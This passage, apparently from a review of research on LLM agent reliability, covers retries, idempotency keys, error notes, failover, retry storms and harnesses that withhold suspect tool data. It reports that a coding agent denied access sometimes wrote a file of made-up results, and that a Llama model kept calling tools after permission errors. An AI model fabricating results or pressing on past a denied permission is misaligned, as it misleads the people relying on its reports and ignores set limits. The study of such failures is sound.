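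For services without keys, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana propose a wrapper around each tool in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026). After an unclear reply, the wrapper waits briefly and checks whether the action took effect. If it did, the wrapper reports success. Otherwise, it resends the request, and if the answer is still unclear, it waits and checks again. They acknowledge that without keys this protection is only best-effort. In Li's tests, a similar wrapper that checked without extra waiting still produced duplicates in 62% of runs with a request in progress, compared with 61% without the wrapper.

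Keys also expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that a draft internet standard lets each server set how long it keeps them, so the harness's longest possible gap between attempts must be shorter than the key's lifetime. Suppose a refund can wait 12 hours in a queue, 6 hours for a job to restart and 8 hours for a circuit breaker to close. The last attempt could then come 26 hours after the first, when a 24-hour key would no longer protect the refund.

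### How an error reaches the model

After an error, a model can repeat the call, change it or stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested whether the error's position in the conversation affects that choice. The experiment used 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of error, each with one correct response. The model should repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct it after a bad argument, and tell the user if it lacks permission.

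One of their studies compared five ways of presenting the same error:

| Form | Is the failed call still in the conversation? | Where the error and advice appear |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Yes | Error in the tool's result, with no advice |
| Advice added | Yes | Both in the tool's result |
| Call removed | No | In a note, usually at the end of the user's earlier message |
| New message | Yes | In a note in a new user message after the failed call |
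| Call removed, new message | No | In a note in a new user message |

The advice was a single sentence, such as one saying that retrying the same call should succeed. In an earlier study, when the error was in its usual place, five of the six models repeated the call at most 37% of the time after a temporary fault. When a note replaced the failed call, the same five almost always responded correctly to temporary faults and bad arguments, even without advice.

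But removing the failed call caused a serious problem in Llama models. After a permission error, Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools in all 60 test cases, even when the note told it not to. Adding a new user message after the failed call made it stop in 59 of 60 cases. On 30 failure points from real coding sessions, adding this message also raised correct responses by 34 percentage points over the unchanged form for each of the two models tested, to 56% and 58%.

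Part of that 34-point gain comes from the advice on what to do. In practice, software has to identify the kind of error from its wording. On the ToolMaze benchmark, Woo and colleagues' software gave the right advice for 30% of explicit errors, wrong advice for 4% and none for the rest. Success on explicit errors still rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for larger ones. There was no measurable gain on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet.

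The notes also made a coding agent more honest when a service refused it access. It reported the problem in all 12 runs with notes, but in only 7 of 12 without them. In the other 5, it wrote a file of made-up results. The sample is small, but inventing data is a serious failure.

The same method could be dangerous for refunds, because an agent told that a timeout is temporary and advised to retry could pay the customer twice. Woo and colleagues didn't test side effects such as payments, and they recommend limiting retry advice to calls that are safe to repeat. Their results may also not apply to the strongest current models, which they didn't test.

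### Keeping the conversation during failover

ContinuityBench, the failover test by Pandey and Singh, checks whether a backup model receives the earlier conversation. In each of 150 made-up conversations, the user mentions a fact, such as a favorite cuisine, and asks about it several turns later. When the user asks, the test cuts off the main model, GPT-4o mini, and switches to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over five rounds, or 750 failovers, the backup recalled the fact 744 times (99.2%) when the router sent it the whole conversation. It never recalled the fact when the router sent only the last message.

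The zero was inevitable, because a model can't recall something it never received. Pandey and Singh describe sending only the last message as standard practice, but elsewhere they explain that an ordinary chat request already contains the full conversation, and that the gateways LiteLLM and Portkey forward the same request to the backup. Those gateways would therefore normally preserve the history. Both work for Metriqual, whose own gateway stores conversations, so they have a commercial interest in showing that other gateways lose them.

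The 99.2% figure is more informative because it shows that one company's model can reliably continue a short text conversation begun by another's. The test didn't include tool calls, so it doesn't show whether a backup could take over a half-finished refund.

Agents can also lose state in ways the benchmark didn't measure. Some providers store the conversation on their own servers, so the harness sends only the new message and an identifier. If such a provider goes down, a backup provider can't use the identifier, and files uploaded to the original provider may also be out of reach. A harness can avoid both problems by keeping its own copy of the conversation and files. It must also check that the history fits the backup's context window and that switching doesn't remove a guardrail.

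Storing conversations in a gateway also creates risks. In an early version of the test software, a bug let simultaneous conversations overwrite one another's history. With 100 conversations running at once, the backup recalled the right fact only about 28% of the time, because it was receiving pieces of other conversations. In a shop's system, the same bug could send one customer's order details to another.

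### The retry storm

The 100 simultaneous conversations also caused the retry storm mentioned earlier. Pandey and Singh's first backup was a free version of Google's Gemini, limited to 15 requests a minute. When the main provider failed, all 100 conversations switched to it at once. Gemini accepted a few requests and rejected the rest, and the rejected conversations all retried exactly two seconds later. At that pace, 100 callers would send about 3,000 requests a minute, or 200 times the limit. The test software eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

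The researchers credit exponential backoff with jitter for fixing the problem. But their final 750 failovers used only Claude as the backup, so those results don't show that backoff works under the limit of 15 requests a minute. It probably wouldn't have been enough, because 100 requests at that rate take almost seven minutes even with perfect spacing, while the software's five retries would all be over in about 36 seconds. A shop needs a backup account with enough capacity for its normal traffic, or a queue that releases requests at the permitted rate.

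### Withholding suspect data

Retries and failover don't help when a tool returns false data with a status of 200. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tests a harness that checks such data and can withhold it from the model. The paper reports silent failures in 11 of 15 public research services. Some services ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of every record, which in one case was 691 times too high.

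The harness checks a count by sending the service two more queries. To check the number of damaged orders a shop had in November, for example, it also requests the number of undamaged orders and the total number of orders. If 40 of 500 orders were damaged, the first two counts should be 40 and 460, which add up to 500. If the service ignores the "damaged" filter, it returns 500 for both, and the harness detects the fault because they add up to 1,000.

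The main experiment asked seven open-weight models to count records in a simulated catalog with faults like this.

| What the harness did | Wrong answers, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32% to 87% |
| Warned the model that the count had failed a check | 70.1% | 19% to 87% |
| Warned the model and allowed it to say the answer was unknown | 18.2% | 0% to 59% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0% to 3.7% |

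After a warning, the models' stated confidence fell, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. In a related test, another language model flagged suspect counts, but the agents still reported those counts in 77.4% of the flagged runs. Allowing the models to answer "unknown" helped a great deal, though the benefit varied by model. Three GPT-5.6 models averaged 70.2% wrong answers without protection and 0.5% when the harness withheld the data.

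Withholding data mostly prevented wrong answers and did not produce more correct ones. On the faulty tasks, 95.8% of answers were "unknown", and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. That is worthwhile for a shop if a person can look up the order, but not if nobody is available. When no fault was present, accuracy was 84.9% both with and without the protection.

The 1.7% also applies only to faults that the check can detect. On six new kinds of fault, the harness reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. A version that tried to repair counts gave more correct answers on the new faults, but it marked 49 wrong repairs as verified.

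For misnamed filters, a simpler check worked just as well. On nine real services with slightly wrong documentation, rejecting any request that used an unlisted parameter cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0%. Here the agents did recover, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to about 71%. This agrees with the SilentProbe finding that machine-readable rules turn silent failures into visible errors.

### Matching the repair to the fault

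*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes a harness that combines several remedies. It classifies each failure and picks a suitable repair, such as retrying after a timeout, correcting a bad argument in a tool call or refetching outdated data. A verifier then checks the result, and the harness limits the number of repairs.

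On 100 simulated tasks, this harness succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for replanning the whole task. With only one repair allowed, the gap widened, with success rates of 94.0% for the harness, 85.3% for simple retries and 88.2% for replanning. Removing the step that classifies failures lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7% in runs where faults could occur, which suggests that choosing the right repair matters.

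When tools returned wrong but plausible output, the harness with the verifier gave no silently wrong answers, while the methods without a verifier gave wrong answers 13.2% to 17.6% of the time. But the verifier used the tasks' own success criteria, so it effectively had the correct answers. A real shop can check refund amounts this way, but not most written answers.

The main experiments also simulated the model's behavior. When Babu and Agrawal used a live model in 90 runs, simple retries, replanning and the self-healing harness all succeeded every time. In a separate live test, the harness succeeded in all 30 runs with the verifier and 29 of 30 without it. These tests therefore show that the harness can run with a live model, but not that it outperforms simple retries.

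### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotency keys and reconciliation | Lost replies and repeated requests | A service that supports keys, and more record-keeping | The harness |
| Checking before a retry | Lost replies | An extra lookup, and sometimes a long wait | The model or the harness |
| A note explaining the error | Visible tool errors | Some repeated processing of the conversation | The model, using advice from the harness |
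| Forwarding the full conversation | A provider outage during a conversation | Storage and longer requests | The harness |
| Withholding suspect data | False data with a status of 200 | Extra queries and fewer answers | The harness |
| Classifying failures and verifying repairs | Several kinds of visible error, and wrong output if the verifier can recognize it | About one more call per task than simple retries | The harness |

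In a provider outage, only the harness can act. The experiment on withheld data also shows that results are more consistent across models when the harness makes the decisions. But the model isn't always the weak point. When strong models could check the service's records after a lost reply, they almost never repeated the action. They failed when those records didn't yet show whether the action had gone through, and a harness with the same information would have failed too.

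None of these studies tested all the remedies together, and some could conflict. For example, the self-healing harness may switch to an equivalent tool after a timeout. That is reasonable for looking up an order, but it could issue a refund twice if the first payment company is still processing the request when the harness switches to a second. An idempotency key wouldn't prevent this, because neither company would recognize the other's key.
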